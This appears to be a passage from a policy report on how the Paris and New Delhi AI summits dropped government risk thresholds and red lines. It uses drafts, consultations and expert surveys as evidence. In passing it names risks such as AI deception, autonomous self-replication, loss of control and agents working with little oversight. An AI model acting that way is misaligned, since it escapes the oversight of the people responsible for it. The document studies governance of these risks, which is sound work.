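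The xAI and Anthropic cases are too few to establish a pattern, so researchers could also compare every dated revision of a threshold with the test results and release dates of the models it covered. If companies loosened thresholds mainly when a model was about to reach them or had just done so, there would be little case for letting companies judge themselves. Regulators in California and Brussels are well placed to request the internal records needed for this comparison.

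## Why did no government thresholds appear in Paris?

The ministers in Seoul had wanted proposals for thresholds on severe risk to be ready before the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. The Paris declaration contains no threshold, no proposal for one and no plan to resume the work, and its signatories did not explain what had happened to the proposals. The three plausible reasons are that the French hosts wanted a summit about opportunity, that Donald Trump had just returned to the White House, and that nobody was sure how to set a threshold. The dates of the documents make it possible to judge how much each reason mattered.

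### What the signatories agreed

The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) sets out six priorities: wider access to AI; AI that is open, ethical, safe and trustworthy; innovation without concentrated markets; good outcomes for workers; environmental sustainability; and better international coordination. Nine countries launched a platform to support AI projects in the public interest. The signatories welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use and backed a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs.

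The Paris statement includes safety in several lists of desirable things, but only one short paragraph deals with it directly. In that paragraph, the signatories commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits as "essential in progressing international cooperation on AI safety", noted "the voluntary commitments launched there", and promised to keep addressing AI's risks to "information integrity" (roughly, the risk of disinformation).

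In diplomatic language, noting a commitment only records that it exists. "Voluntary commitments" most naturally refers to the companies' pledges, so the Paris paragraph does not mention the ministers' own plan for thresholds. The only specific danger in the paragraph is disinformation, which is not on the scientists' Beijing list. The Paris text omits the dangers governments had named at earlier summits: biological misuse, cyberattacks and loss of control at Bletchley, and chemical weapons, deception and autonomous replication in Seoul.

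The Statement ends by listing upcoming events where the signatories would follow up on their commitments, including a summit in Kigali and the World AI Conference. The list omits the next summit in the series, and nobody set a new date for the threshold proposals.

The AI Action Summit lists 58 states, the European Union and the African Union Commission as signatories. They include China, which had stayed out of the Seoul agreements, and 21 of the 27 countries that had made the plan for thresholds. The United States and Britain were the most prominent non-signatories, and Wildeford, in *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*, also names Israel, Saudi Arabia, Turkey and the Philippines. France led the drafting, but most of the governments behind the Seoul plan accepted a text that left the plan out.

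### The leaked draft

About ten days before the summit ended, several people gave a draft of the Statement to Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy. Transformer's *Leaked* reproduces the whole draft, dated 30 January 2025. The draft's safety paragraph matches the final version word for word.

Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* described the two texts as identical, which is nearly right. The final version adds a note limiting the Statement to civil uses of AI, and footnotes that name the platform's nine founding members and refer to an older UN process on the information society. None of these additions changes how the Statement treats risk.

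The safety language did not change in the last days of the negotiations. Somebody may have tried to strengthen it and failed, but the final text shows no sign of this. The leaked draft also cannot show whether a version from the autumn of 2024 mentioned thresholds. An earlier draft would be far more useful for working out why thresholds were missing, because by 30 January Trump had been president for ten days.

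### What the consultations asked for

The organisers had plenty of outside advice. From September to December 2024, five organisations ran two consultations in partnership with the French presidency. The organisations included Make.org, which runs online public consultations, and The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance.

In the citizen consultation, people proposed ideas and voted on those of others. The consultation's report, *What are your ideas for shaping AI to serve the public good?* (2024), counts 11,661 participants and 121,325 votes. Popular proposals included restricting AI to certain uses, with limits suggested in schools, recruitment and the arms sector. Proposals to keep AI under human control were also popular.

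The online results of *What are your ideas for shaping AI to serve the public good?* show 86 per cent support for monitoring AI's expansion and defining its role in society, and 81 per cent for stronger legal frameworks. Participants were much more divided over banning AI outright, with 44 per cent in favour of one such proposal and 38 per cent against.

These participants were volunteers, and people aged 55 and over cast 53 per cent of the votes but make up 42 per cent of the comparison population. The results are therefore a weak guide to public opinion, but they show that the organisers had heard a demand for limits. People mostly wanted limits on where others could use AI, whereas the Beijing red lines mostly concern what a system is able to do.

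The Future Society led the other consultation, which involved more than 200 experts from universities, non-profits, unions and scientific organisations. Its *Citizens and Experts Unite* reports strong support for a report card on companies' commitments and for "clear thresholds for oversight". The published summaries of the results do not mention red lines by name.

The organisers presented the combined results on 9 December 2024 at the OECD's headquarters in Paris. Make.org announced them in *Consultations ahead of the AI Summit*, where Anne Bouverot, who led the summit's preparations, thanked the participants and said she was glad "that they are calling us to action".

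After the summit, The Future Society and the French think tank Renaissance Numérique credited it with partly closing the gaps, but still saw a need for concrete, enforceable mechanisms (Jeanmaire, Galissaire et al., 2025, *10 AI Governance Priorities*). The table below compares the main requests from the consultations with the results.

| Request | Result in Paris |
|---|---|
| An international scientific panel on AI risks | Renewed support for a planned UN panel |
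| A report card on companies' commitments | None in the Statement |
| Clear thresholds for oversight | None in the Statement |
| A task force on disruption to jobs | A network of observatories |
| A public ranking of models by sustainability | The AI Energy Score Leaderboard |
| Mandatory efficiency standards that auditors can check | None in the Statement |
| An initiative for shared AI resources | Current AI, a public interest foundation |

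People who wanted a new institution, a study or a ranking generally got something like it, but those who wanted rules for companies, or a way to grade them, did not. Someone can support the efficiency standards without believing that AI might ever escape human control, so their absence suggests that the organisers were avoiding rules in general. The *AI Action Summit report* from ITU, the UN agency for digital technologies, similarly describes the summit's approach to safety as one that "looked to tools not rules".

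Red lines did come up at an official side event on 11 February, where 61 participants suggested ways to fill the gaps in AI governance. Jeanmaire and colleagues condensed the suggestions into ten and asked civil society organisations to rank them. The 44 organisations that replied gave legally binding red lines the highest average score, 7.25 out of 10, and holding regular AI summits the lowest, 3.16.

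The sample was small, and the proposed red lines covered systems "incompatible with human rights obligations", a much broader category than the Beijing list. But red lines were raised in a session in Paris, which is the second level of uptake.

### What experts were doing about thresholds

Work on thresholds had continued after Seoul, mostly among experts. In July 2024 the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, launched a consultation on them. Its *Public consultation on risk thresholds for advanced AI systems* names Stuart Russell, a convener of the scientists' dialogues, as a co-chair of the expert group behind the consultation.

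A survey followed in September and October. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports that 166 of the 379 invited experts took part. They rated 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The table gives the average scores for some of the statements.

| Statement, in shortened form | Average score |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
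| Conflicts of interest can influence how people set thresholds | 1.54 |
| Developers should pause if a system crosses a red line | 1.27 |
| Unreliable estimates of risk make risk thresholds hard to set | 1.23 |
| The limits of current tests make capability thresholds hard to set | 1.21 |
| Panels of different stakeholders should set thresholds | 1.08 |
| Some thresholds should be red lines | 1.01 |
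| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| Companies alone should set them now, and governments eventually | −1.03 |
| Companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

The survey defined a red line as a capability that is unacceptable whatever safeguards the developer adds, and reproduced the Beijing list as the most relevant example. The experts supported such limits and clearly rejected leaving thresholds to companies until governments were ready, an approach close to what had happened since Seoul.

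They agreed much less about how to choose a threshold or what should happen when a system exceeds one. The average score was exactly zero on whether exceeding a risk threshold should automatically block a release. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that they never directly asked whether thresholds were a suitable tool, so the questionnaire may have led people to assume they were.

The researchers presented preliminary results to the OECD's expert group on 14 November 2024, well before the Paris summit, according to a meeting summary (OECD, 2025). Governments could have used these results to draft the proposals for specific thresholds that ministers in Seoul had wanted, but the survey, which was about what a good threshold should be like, contained no such proposals.

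At the summit, the UK AI Security Institute and the OECD held a session on thresholds. The OECD's blog post about it, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, lists participants from Google DeepMind, Meta, the Frontier Model Forum, SaferAI, the EU AI Office, the non-profit Humane Intelligence, and the nuclear and aviation industries.

The most precise comparison was with aviation, where American regulators require that failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. Several people doubted that anyone could set a similar figure for a technology as new and general as frontier AI. Others objected that the nuclear industry was also new when people began discussing thresholds for it. The nuclear precedent is a good argument for starting early, but it does not show that an early estimate would be reliable.

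The participants also discussed how hard it is to convert one kind of threshold into another. In the biological example, testers can find that a model scores 60. But to turn that score into a yearly probability of an attack, they would also need to know how many people might try, what else those people lack and how often they would fail. Experts can make very different assumptions about all of these.

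Participants agreed more about which dangers to cover, but they warned against groupthink and against applying the same standard to cybercrime, which is well documented, and to AI systems acting autonomously, where the evidence is newer. They also recognised that deciding "how safe is safe enough" is partly a judgement about values, which technical experts cannot settle alone.

The OECD post lists questions still open after the session, including how to measure each type of threshold and what to do when a system crosses one. It says the discussions in Paris "started this urgent process". Nine months earlier, ministers had hoped to have proposals ready by then. The post is probably the best public indication of how little had been settled, though it is not an official account of the governments' work.

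### Why the United States and Britain refused to sign

The American government gave no specific reason for refusing to sign, according to Davies's Euronews report, *'Devoid of any meaning'*. Vice-President JD Vance had attacked excessive regulation in his summit speech. RUSI reports that many observers instead attributed the refusal to the Statement's language about inclusion.

Herbie Bradley, formerly of the UK AI Safety Institute, had predicted the US refusal from the leaked draft. He told Transformer that signing such a text would not be in the new administration's interests. The United States cannot have refused because of thresholds, since the text contained none.

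The British government said it had not signed the declaration because the text lacked "enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security", according to Transformer. Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit* quotes a spokesperson for the prime minister, Keir Starmer, as saying Britain would only sign up to initiatives "in UK national interests".

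The British government did not mention thresholds in its explanation, even though Britain had co-hosted the Seoul summit and its institute had just helped to run the session in Paris. The explanation may therefore not have been a complaint about their absence. If the government meant military questions, Britain had accepted their exclusion before, since the note confining the Statement to civil uses describes this as the approach of previous summits. It may have meant terrorists or criminals misusing civilian AI, which would be much closer to the Seoul agenda.

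Others suspected that Britain was following Washington. Jeni Tennison, who runs the non-profit Connected by Data, wondered whether it was "simply trying to stay on the good side of Trump and US investors". Bradley had said before the summit that if the United States declined to sign, Britain should strongly consider doing the same. These remarks don't prove what ministers were thinking, and they may have had both motives.

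### Was wider participation worth it?

Russell called the declaration's failure to address catastrophic risks "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude". Andrea Miotti, head of the campaign group ControlAI, had described the leaked draft as "wholly devoid of any action to address AI risk".

People concerned with harms that AI already causes were also unhappy with the declaration. David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, told Davies that it did not adequately address real-world risks. Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, said it provided no tools for holding technology companies accountable. Their criticism weakens the claim that Paris simply shifted attention from speculative dangers to present ones, because the signatories set no limits on present dangers either.

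Defenders of the summit point to its participants and what they built. Trisha Ray, writing for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, noted that critics had considered the Global South's presence at Bletchley merely symbolic. India co-chaired the Paris summit, and Chile, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria helped launch Current AI, backed by $400 million. Ray saw this as evidence that countries of the Global South were becoming "architects of the emerging AI order".

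Mike Bracken of the consultancy Public Digital told Computer Weekly that summits matter when they lead to "institutions, money, change and delivery". He cared much more about the new foundation and plans for sharing public data than about the wording of a communiqué.

This is a reasonable defence, and a well-funded foundation may help more people than an unenforced threshold. But wider participation did not require leaving thresholds out. The organisers' own consultations were the largest attempt to bring in new voices, and their results included clear thresholds. A contributor to New America's *An Inside Look into the Paris AI Summit* even thought the summit had missed its chance to address global inequality, the problem where wider participation might have helped most.

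### The host, Washington and the science

The dates count heavily against Trump's return as the main cause.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 May 2024 | Seoul ministers plan threshold proposals before "the AI Action Summit in France" |
| September to December 2024 | Consultations for the Paris summit |
| 5 November 2024 | Trump wins the US presidential election |
| 14 November 2024 | OECD experts see preliminary results on thresholds |
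| 20 January 2025 | Trump takes office |
| 30 January 2025 | Date of the leaked draft |
| 10 and 11 February 2025 | Paris summit |

France dropped "safety" from the summit's title when it took on the event, according to RUSI. The ministers in Seoul already called the next meeting the "AI Action Summit" more than five months before the American election.

Bouverot told members of the French parliament on 5 February 2025 that France had a clear economic objective, which was to put itself and Europe on the world map of AI (official record, Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 31*, 2025). She also wanted to make the subject more concrete, with examples from health, industry, climate and education.

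One member asked whether the word "efficient" in the title of a round table had anything to do with Elon Musk's new US government efficiency department. Bouverot replied that the organisers had chosen the titles well over two weeks earlier, and not for political reasons. Her answer covers only the titles, but it fits the other evidence that the agenda predated the new administration.

Nobody at the two-hour hearing raised the threshold proposals. When a member asked whether an ethics committee might limit the use of AI, particularly in weapons, Google's representative answered by mentioning an existing French ethics committee and his company's own choices.

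The summit's programme followed the same priorities. Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit review* lists its five themes as AI in public services, jobs, innovation and culture, trust, and global AI governance. Companies were due to publish their safety frameworks by then, but RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* notes that the organisers left any follow-up out of the programme. Banners in the main hall read "AI Science, not Science Fiction".

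Trump's return is a poor explanation for the missing thresholds, though it helps to explain why the United States, and perhaps Britain, refused to sign. If French negotiators had been cutting the text to please the new administration, they would surely have started with "inclusive", "diversity" and "sustainable", but all three words survived. The election might still have discouraged other governments from pressing for thresholds that the United States was unlikely to support. An October 2024 draft with thresholds and a December draft without them would be strong evidence of that.

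Real scientific difficulties could easily have kept governments from agreeing on numbers by February. Computer Weekly reports that risks were hard to prioritise in the international scientific review, published shortly before the summit, because of "uncertainty about their severity and likelihood of occurrence". The experts in the OECD survey had similar doubts about tests and estimates.

But the ministers had planned only to develop proposals for consideration, and these could have been provisional. At least eleven companies had published frameworks under the same scientific uncertainty. That uncertainty was also a good reason to give the work more time, which the signatories could have done in a sentence. CFG, a European think tank, had urged the summit in *AI risk thresholds policy recommendations for the AI Action Summit* to begin setting international thresholds, citing the important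 part they already play in other safety-critical industries.

The French agenda therefore best explains why the Statement did not mention thresholds, but it does not explain why the other governments behind the Seoul plan apparently had no proposals of their own. The scientific problems probably account for some of that, but so does the plan itself, because the ministers had made nobody responsible for writing the proposals or following up on them.

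If Britain or South Korea did prepare a paper that France kept off the agenda, France would bear much more of the blame. If there was no such paper, a more sympathetic host could have put thresholds back on the programme but would still have needed somebody to draft them.

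## How did the New Delhi summit treat red lines?

The governments that endorsed the New Delhi Declaration in February 2026 set no limit on AI, promised no further work on thresholds and mentioned none of the dangers on the scientists' Beijing list. Diplomats from at least two countries joined discussions of red lines in New Delhi, but these took place at events outside the negotiations, after officials had settled almost every word of the Declaration.

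### What the governments endorsed

The Embassy of India in Belgrade published the full text as *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026). It has a section for each of the seven pillars, or chakras, into which India divided the summit's work. In each section, the endorsers state a goal and then note or recognise one or more initiatives, nearly all of which they describe as voluntary.

| Pillar | Goal | Initiative |
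|---|---|---|
| Democratizing AI resources | Affordable access to AI for every country | A charter on spreading AI |
| Economic growth and social good | Wide adoption of AI applications | Global AI Impact Commons, a collection of uses that have worked |
| Secure and trusted AI | Trust in AI systems | Trusted AI Commons, a collection of tests and tools, with a guidance note |
| Science | More research infrastructure | A network of scientific institutions |
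| Access for social empowerment | Better access to services and knowledge | A platform for sharing practices |
| Human capital | Training and retraining | Principles for reskilling and a workforce playbook |
| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | AI that uses less energy | Guiding principles and an infrastructure playbook |

The section on secure and trusted AI comes closest to the scientists' subject. The endorsers recognised the importance of better understanding AI's "potential security aspects", and of security in AI systems, "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions, and policy frameworks that enable innovation while promoting the public interest.

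The Declaration does not define "security". The word usually refers to protection against attackers, but a developer could protect a model perfectly against thieves and still leave it able to copy itself onto rented servers. The Beijing red lines would forbid that ability, but the Declaration does not address it.

The New Delhi text does not contain the words "safety" or "risk", or any reference to thresholds, loss of control, weapons, cyberattacks, deception or the earlier summits. Even in Paris, the signatories had commended Bletchley and Seoul and named disinformation as a risk. All of the 27 countries behind the Seoul plan for thresholds except Nigeria and Turkey endorsed the New Delhi text.

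*For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays from the think tank Carnegie India, counts 15 references to AI safety in the main declaration from Bletchley, 14 in Seoul's, 6 in Paris's and none in New Delhi's. These counts are a crude measure, because governments can repeat "safety" without limiting anything, as they did at Bletchley. But the governments in New Delhi also did not name weapons, deception or replication, which had reached the fifth level of uptake in Seoul, a promise of further work by a set date.

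The Trusted AI Commons could still help someone enforce a limit. It is meant to be a shared store of tests, tools and good practice that any country can adapt. In the biological example, it might hold the test on which a model scores 60. But the governments attached no consequence to any score, and the store was slow to appear. In June 2026 Balaraman Ravindran, the Indian computer scientist who had chaired the working group behind it, said his team was still gathering material and had not received enough money to develop new tests.

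### When officials settled the text

The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a paper for EU delegations, contains a revised draft of the Declaration dated 10 February, six days before the summit opened. The draft matches the final version except for small grammar and spelling corrections and a blank space for the list of countries. By 13 February the Council was circulating the Declaration for the European Commission to endorse.

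Nothing said during the summit week therefore changed the substance. As in Paris, the important decisions came earlier, and there is little public record of them. DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026) reports two changes. Negotiators renamed a proposed "AI Safety Commons" the Trusted AI Commons, and the final text omitted the word "inclusivity", a central theme of Prime Minister Narendra Modi's speech. DGA Group believes that outside pressure softened some provisions, but does not identify who applied it. Both changes must predate the draft of 10 February, which already has the new name and lacks "inclusivity".

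### Why the number of endorsers varies

Published counts of the endorsers range from 86 to more than 90, partly because some include international organisations and partly because countries kept joining. Dawn's *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026) reports 86 countries. Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026) adds two international organisations, for a total of 88 on 21 February.

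Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala then signed, bringing the total to 91 countries and organisations by 24 February, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The embassy's list has 89 names because it includes Bangladesh but not the other two. The two organisations on the list are the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Singh and colleagues give a later figure of 92, but they use it for countries and organisations together in one essay and for countries alone in another.

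The United States, China, Britain, Russia, Ukraine, Iran and Israel all endorsed the Declaration. Governments this hostile to one another can agree most easily on a text that requires little of them.

### What the companies promised

India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced a separate set of company pledges, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, on 19 February, as IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* (2026) reports. Thirteen developers signed them, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and the Indian company Sarvam AI.

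They promised to analyse how people use their AI systems and publish the results in anonymous, aggregated form. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* quotes the Indian ministry, which wanted evidence on "jobs, skills, productivity, and economic transformation". They also promised to test their systems more thoroughly in under-represented languages and cultural settings.

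Neither promise concerns intolerable risk. Unlike the companies in Seoul, the New Delhi signatories did not have to set a threshold, and they would not have to hold back a model whatever they found. The new pledges did not cancel the Seoul ones, but the companies and the Indian government passed up an obvious chance to ask which companies had kept them.

The pledge on languages could modestly improve safety. For example, a developer's filter might block a question about nerve agents in English but allow it in Odia, an Indian language. Testing the safeguards in Odia could reveal the gap. DGA Group reads the pledge as extending safety testing to more languages, but a company could also fulfil it by checking only whether its model's answers are accurate and fluent.

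Ravindran said that two companies had declined to sign even these light promises, but he did not name them or give their reasons. He defended the pledge on usage data as a first step, arguing that governments cannot tell which problems to worry about until somebody measures them. That makes sense for jobs, where the effects show up in how people use AI, but it works less well for the dangers on the Beijing list. Regulators would want to know whether a model can help build a weapon before anyone uses it that way.

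### The panel on enforcing red lines

As part of the summit, the Ada Lovelace Institute held a panel at Bharat Mandapam, the summit's venue, on 18 February. IT for Change, an Indian non-profit whose director was one of the speakers, described the panel's aims in a notice, *Towards a Multilateral Agreement on Enforcing Red Lines* (2026). Governments and experts would discuss which risks and harms are unacceptable, whether countries could agree on them, and how to enforce an agreement.

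The best available account of the panel is a short report in CUTS's *THE TALK* (2026), a daily bulletin from an Indian policy organisation. The panel included Guilherme Fitzgibbon Alves Pereira of Brazil's foreign ministry and Marielle Mumenthaler of Switzerland's. Brazil favoured separate rules for each sector, fitted to its particular risks. Switzerland wanted to turn general principles into concrete, enforceable mechanisms. The bulletin also describes a Kenyan position, that lasting inequalities leave Global South countries with little say in how the world governs AI, but it lists no Kenyan speaker. Someone may have joined late or spoken from the audience, so it is unclear whether this was the Kenyan government's view.

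Pereira and Mumenthaler were officials, not ministers. Both their countries endorsed the Declaration, but neither the two officials nor their governments put these ideas into it. The three positions also differ in how well they fit a red line. The Swiss position is compatible with the scientists' proposals, which always included enforcement. The Brazilian position fits less well because it points towards regulating uses, and separate rules for hospitals and banks would not stop a developer from building a model that can carry out cyberattacks on its own. The Kenyan complaint is about who decides, so it would apply equally to a limit that Kenya's government liked.

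According to CUTS, the speakers agreed that red lines must be measurable, adaptive and inclusive, and that countries should keep working on them through the UN even though a single treaty remains distant. "Adaptive" is hard to reconcile with a limit that holds under all circumstances. The speakers may have meant that regulators should update the tests as AI changes, and the scientists would agree with that. If they meant that governments should be able to move the limit itself, they were describing a threshold rather than a red line.

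Another group of researchers and civil society groups, most of them from the Global South, held a roundtable the same day on the sidelines of the summit and gave "red line" a much broader meaning. *AI Governance from the South* (Shobhit S. and Sanjay, 2026) summarises the discussion. The participants first set "baselines", conditions that must hold wherever anyone makes or uses AI, such as fair access to computing power and data. They then defined a red line as the point where someone breaches a baseline. One red line forbids exclusive control over the inputs to AI development if that control shuts out new companies.

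The roundtable's organisers thought the usual approach too narrow because prohibiting a use such as weapons development does not address who owns the technology or who bears its burdens. They believed that talk of "AI safety" narrows attention further, to technical and often speculative risks. Their definition may bring more countries into the discussion, but it also makes agreement harder to recognise. A government could support "red lines" on market power while rejecting every limit in the Beijing statement, and testing a model could not show whether anyone had crossed a line about market structure.

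Red lines reached the second level of uptake in New Delhi because they were voiced in a session, the Ada Lovelace panel. But the panel's audience was much less powerful than the ministers Brian Tse had addressed in Seoul.

### What scientists and officials asked for

Two days later, at the AI Safety Connect session, Stuart Russell said that researchers had to learn how to build safe systems and governments had to ensure that "those systems and only those systems" get built. He argued that the governments' task requires international coordination because harms such as psychological damage to young people or the loss of human control cross borders, so countries had to prevent them from originating anywhere.

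The other speakers were mostly officials, and they gave more practical advice. Mathias Cormann, the OECD's secretary-general, said that "occasionally we should slow down", or even pause, to test and audit systems. He did not say what should trigger a pause. He mainly wanted companies to report failures and near misses, with no penalty for those that did so in good faith. This reporting could in time lead to an international centre that passes alerts between governments and laboratories. Twenty-five organisations in nine countries had already filed reports under a related scheme for describing how they manage risk.

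Josephine Teo, now Singapore's minister for digital development and information, compared AI with air traffic. A very large aircraft leaves so much turbulence that the next one must wait before taking off, and a transport minister cannot guess how long. Researchers have to study the problem and test the answer in a tropical thunderstorm as well as in calm weather. If every country then chose a different distance between aircraft, airlines would struggle to comply. Her example shows how to set a good shared threshold and why ministers could not have set one during a summit week.

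Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, said that rules are strong only on paper unless an agency enforces them. The most drastic proposal came up when the moderator questioned Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. In October 2025, the institute had called for a ban on developing superintelligence, roughly AI that far surpasses people at most mental work, until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. According to Digital Watch, Tallinn thought political pressure could make a ban feasible. An early investor in both DeepMind and Anthropic, he saw the main danger in the race between leading laboratories and doubted that investors could still restrain them.

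Yoshua Bengio discussed the new edition of the international scientific report at another session that day. He called AI agents the most important change since 2025, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026). An agent may work for hours or days with passwords and internet access, so it gets less oversight than a chatbot, whose answers a person usually reads before acting on them. Agents had also begun to interact with one another, and he found the early signs concerning.

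Bengio and the sociologist Alondra Nelson, a senior adviser to the report, saw a gap between such evidence and legislation. The report's contributors deliberately recommend no policies. Bengio suggested that scientists could set out several options and their likely consequences, and leave the choice to governments. For thresholds, scientists might list possible cut-off scores on a test and the errors each would cause. This would give ministers who wanted to resume the Seoul work a starting point they had lacked in Paris.

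The day before the summit, the Future of Life Institute (2026) had sent its own recommendations to Modi and three senior colleagues. The institute wanted countries to commit to measures against large-scale risks, including loss of control and help with weapons, and to obtain "commensurate safety guarantees from AI developers". It asked for more frequent summits because a yearly meeting might be too slow. It also proposed a closed briefing for senior officials on a cyberattack that Anthropic had disclosed in November 2025, in which AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work.

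The recommendations do not use the term "red line", but one resembles the Beijing plan to make market access depend on safety rules. The institute urged emerging economies to combine their buying power and demand testing before foreign companies deploy their systems, citing India's 900 million consumers as leverage. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, doubted that other countries have much leverage. He told TIME that frontier development is so concentrated in the United States, and to a lesser extent in China, that nothing forces those two to coordinate with anyone else. Both views could be right if buyers can influence how companies sell a model but not whether they build it. That influence would help limit misuse by customers but do little about a dangerous system inside a laboratory.

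### The American and Chinese positions

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, led the American case. "We totally reject global governance of AI," he said on 20 February (Perrigo, 2026, *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says*, TIME). He told other countries that technological self-sufficiency was unrealistic and offered them American systems. That week, India also joined Pax Silica, a separate US-led alliance to secure semiconductor supplies (Fortune, 2026).

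The United States then endorsed the Declaration. Brookings (2026), a Washington think tank, takes this as a sign that the American government may support voluntary cooperation even while opposing formal global bodies. That is plausible, but the endorsement is weak evidence for it, because the Declaration contains no obligation that Kratsios would have had to reject.

Perrigo described China as "all but absent" from the summit, which fell in the week of Chinese New Year. India and China are also strategic rivals, so the low attendance need not reflect a view about AI safety. Chinese officials took part in Seoul but their government did not sign, whereas in New Delhi it signed but sent few people. The scientists needed Chinese and American officials to discuss the same specific limits and both sign the result, which did not happen at either summit.

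Some company heads spoke more frankly about the dangers than governments did. Sam Altman of OpenAI told the summit that early forms of superintelligence might be only a couple of years away and warned that the technology could lead to a global totalitarian regime. DGA Group found that weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control came up often at side events but were largely missing from public discussions among political and industry leaders.

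### India's case and its critics

In *Did India's AI Summit Get Safety Right?* (Singh and Ravindran, 2026), Ravindran rejects the idea that India abandoned safety. He argues that it would have been wrong to open a summit in the Global South by discussing a tiny probability of extinction, when AI could improve basic health care, education and government services for people who lack them. He thinks countries should encourage deployment and work out the necessary safeguards as it happens.

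He also argued that poorer countries lack the tests and data to judge whether an AI system is safe for their own populations. This is a serious point in favour of the Trusted AI Commons, because a government without tests could not enforce a red line even if it had signed one. But it supports building tests alongside limits, and does not explain why the Declaration mentioned no dangers.

Ravindran estimated that more than 60 per cent of the summit's events dealt with access, safety, cross-border collaboration and related matters. This category is so broad that the estimate gives little indication of how many events dealt with severe risk. Twenty-two countries endorsed his working group's guidance note on AI governance, which lists issues that a national policy should address but doesn't prescribe answers. He said that almost none of those countries would have supported a prescriptive note.

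India was willing to restrict AI at home. On 10 February it had announced strict rules on deepfakes, with takedown deadlines as short as three hours. After talks between Modi and France's president, Emmanuel Macron, it also seemed ready to limit children's use of social media. Both governments could evidently accept firm rules where they saw people already being hurt. In their speeches, according to DGA Group, Modi focused on inclusivity and Macron on avoiding dependence on wholly American or wholly Chinese AI.

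Derechos Digitales (2026), a Latin American digital rights group, accused the summit of promoting rapid deployment while deliberately avoiding "the question of limits, responsibilities and remedies". The group shares India's concern for the Global South, so its objection cannot be dismissed as a rich country's worry about remote dangers.

*The AI Governance Void* (2026), by Global Partners Digital, another civil society group, reports that people on the sidelines of the summit wanted clearer red lines for AI's capacities and uses. It illustrates the need for them with an event from about a week after the summit, when the US government cut ties with Anthropic and designated it a national security risk because the company would not remove safeguards against using its systems for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

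Global Partners Digital believes agreed limits would help companies refuse such demands. The dispute does show how exposed a company is when it defends a limit alone. But it was about what a government may do with AI. The Beijing list mostly leaves that question aside, and the Paris signatories had expressly limited their text to civil uses, so a summit agreement on the scientists' red lines would probably not have protected Anthropic.

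### Closed to limits, or a trade for signatures?

The text may be this empty because India never wanted limits in it, or because Indian negotiators gave up stronger content to win the American and British endorsements that France had failed to get.

There is good evidence that negotiators traded wording for signatures. Observers had blamed the American refusal to sign in Paris partly on the language of inclusion, and the New Delhi Declaration dropped "inclusivity". It also dropped "safety", after Britain had renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and the United States had removed "safety" from the name of its own. The Declaration's preferred term, "secure", would have suited both governments. On 20 February, when more than 70 countries had signed and Vaishnaw hoped to pass 80, he said of the signatures, "We are just trying to maximize the number" (Arab News, *Global AI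 summit in India still without final statement*).

The evidence that India gave up limits in exchange for the American government's signature is much weaker. The AI Safety Commons, the only safety proposal that negotiators are known to have altered, was already a store of tests and tools before it was renamed, and it contained no threshold that India could have given up. The company commitments also offer little evidence of a trade. They did not need that signature, so India could have asked American developers to report on their 2024 thresholds while keeping the Declaration bland. Instead it asked for usage data and language tests, which were its own priorities.

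The desire for American and British support therefore probably explains some of the vocabulary, and India's own agenda explains most of the silence about limits. A draft from before 10 February could overturn this judgement if it mentioned severe risks or the Seoul plan, because India would then have had something substantial to trade for that support. The Council of the EU may hold such drafts, because the one it circulated that day was labelled "revised", and researchers can request them under the EU's rules on access to documents.

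The summit as a whole was partly open to discussion of red lines. The organisers gave the panel on enforcing them a place at the main venue, where a Swiss diplomat discussed enforceable mechanisms a year before Switzerland was due to host. But they provided no way for the panel's discussion to influence the Declaration, which European officials already had in nearly final form eight days earlier.

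## Can a summit of this kind agree a limit at all?

No government at any of the four summits accepted a limit on AI, but four meetings are too few to show that the format cannot produce one. Comparing individual tasks within the series is more informative than comparing whole summits. Participants generally finished the tasks that a named person or company was responsible for and let the others lapse.

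### Comparing the four formats

| | Bletchley Park | Seoul | Paris | New Delhi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the agenda | Britain | South Korea and Britain | France, with India as co-chair | India |
| Countries behind the main text | 28 | 27 | 58 | 86, later about 90 |
| Did the US and China both endorse it? | Yes | No, China stayed out | No, the US stayed out | Yes |
| Highest level of uptake | Fourth: named as a risk | Fifth: further work by a date | Second: voiced in a session | Second: voiced in a session |

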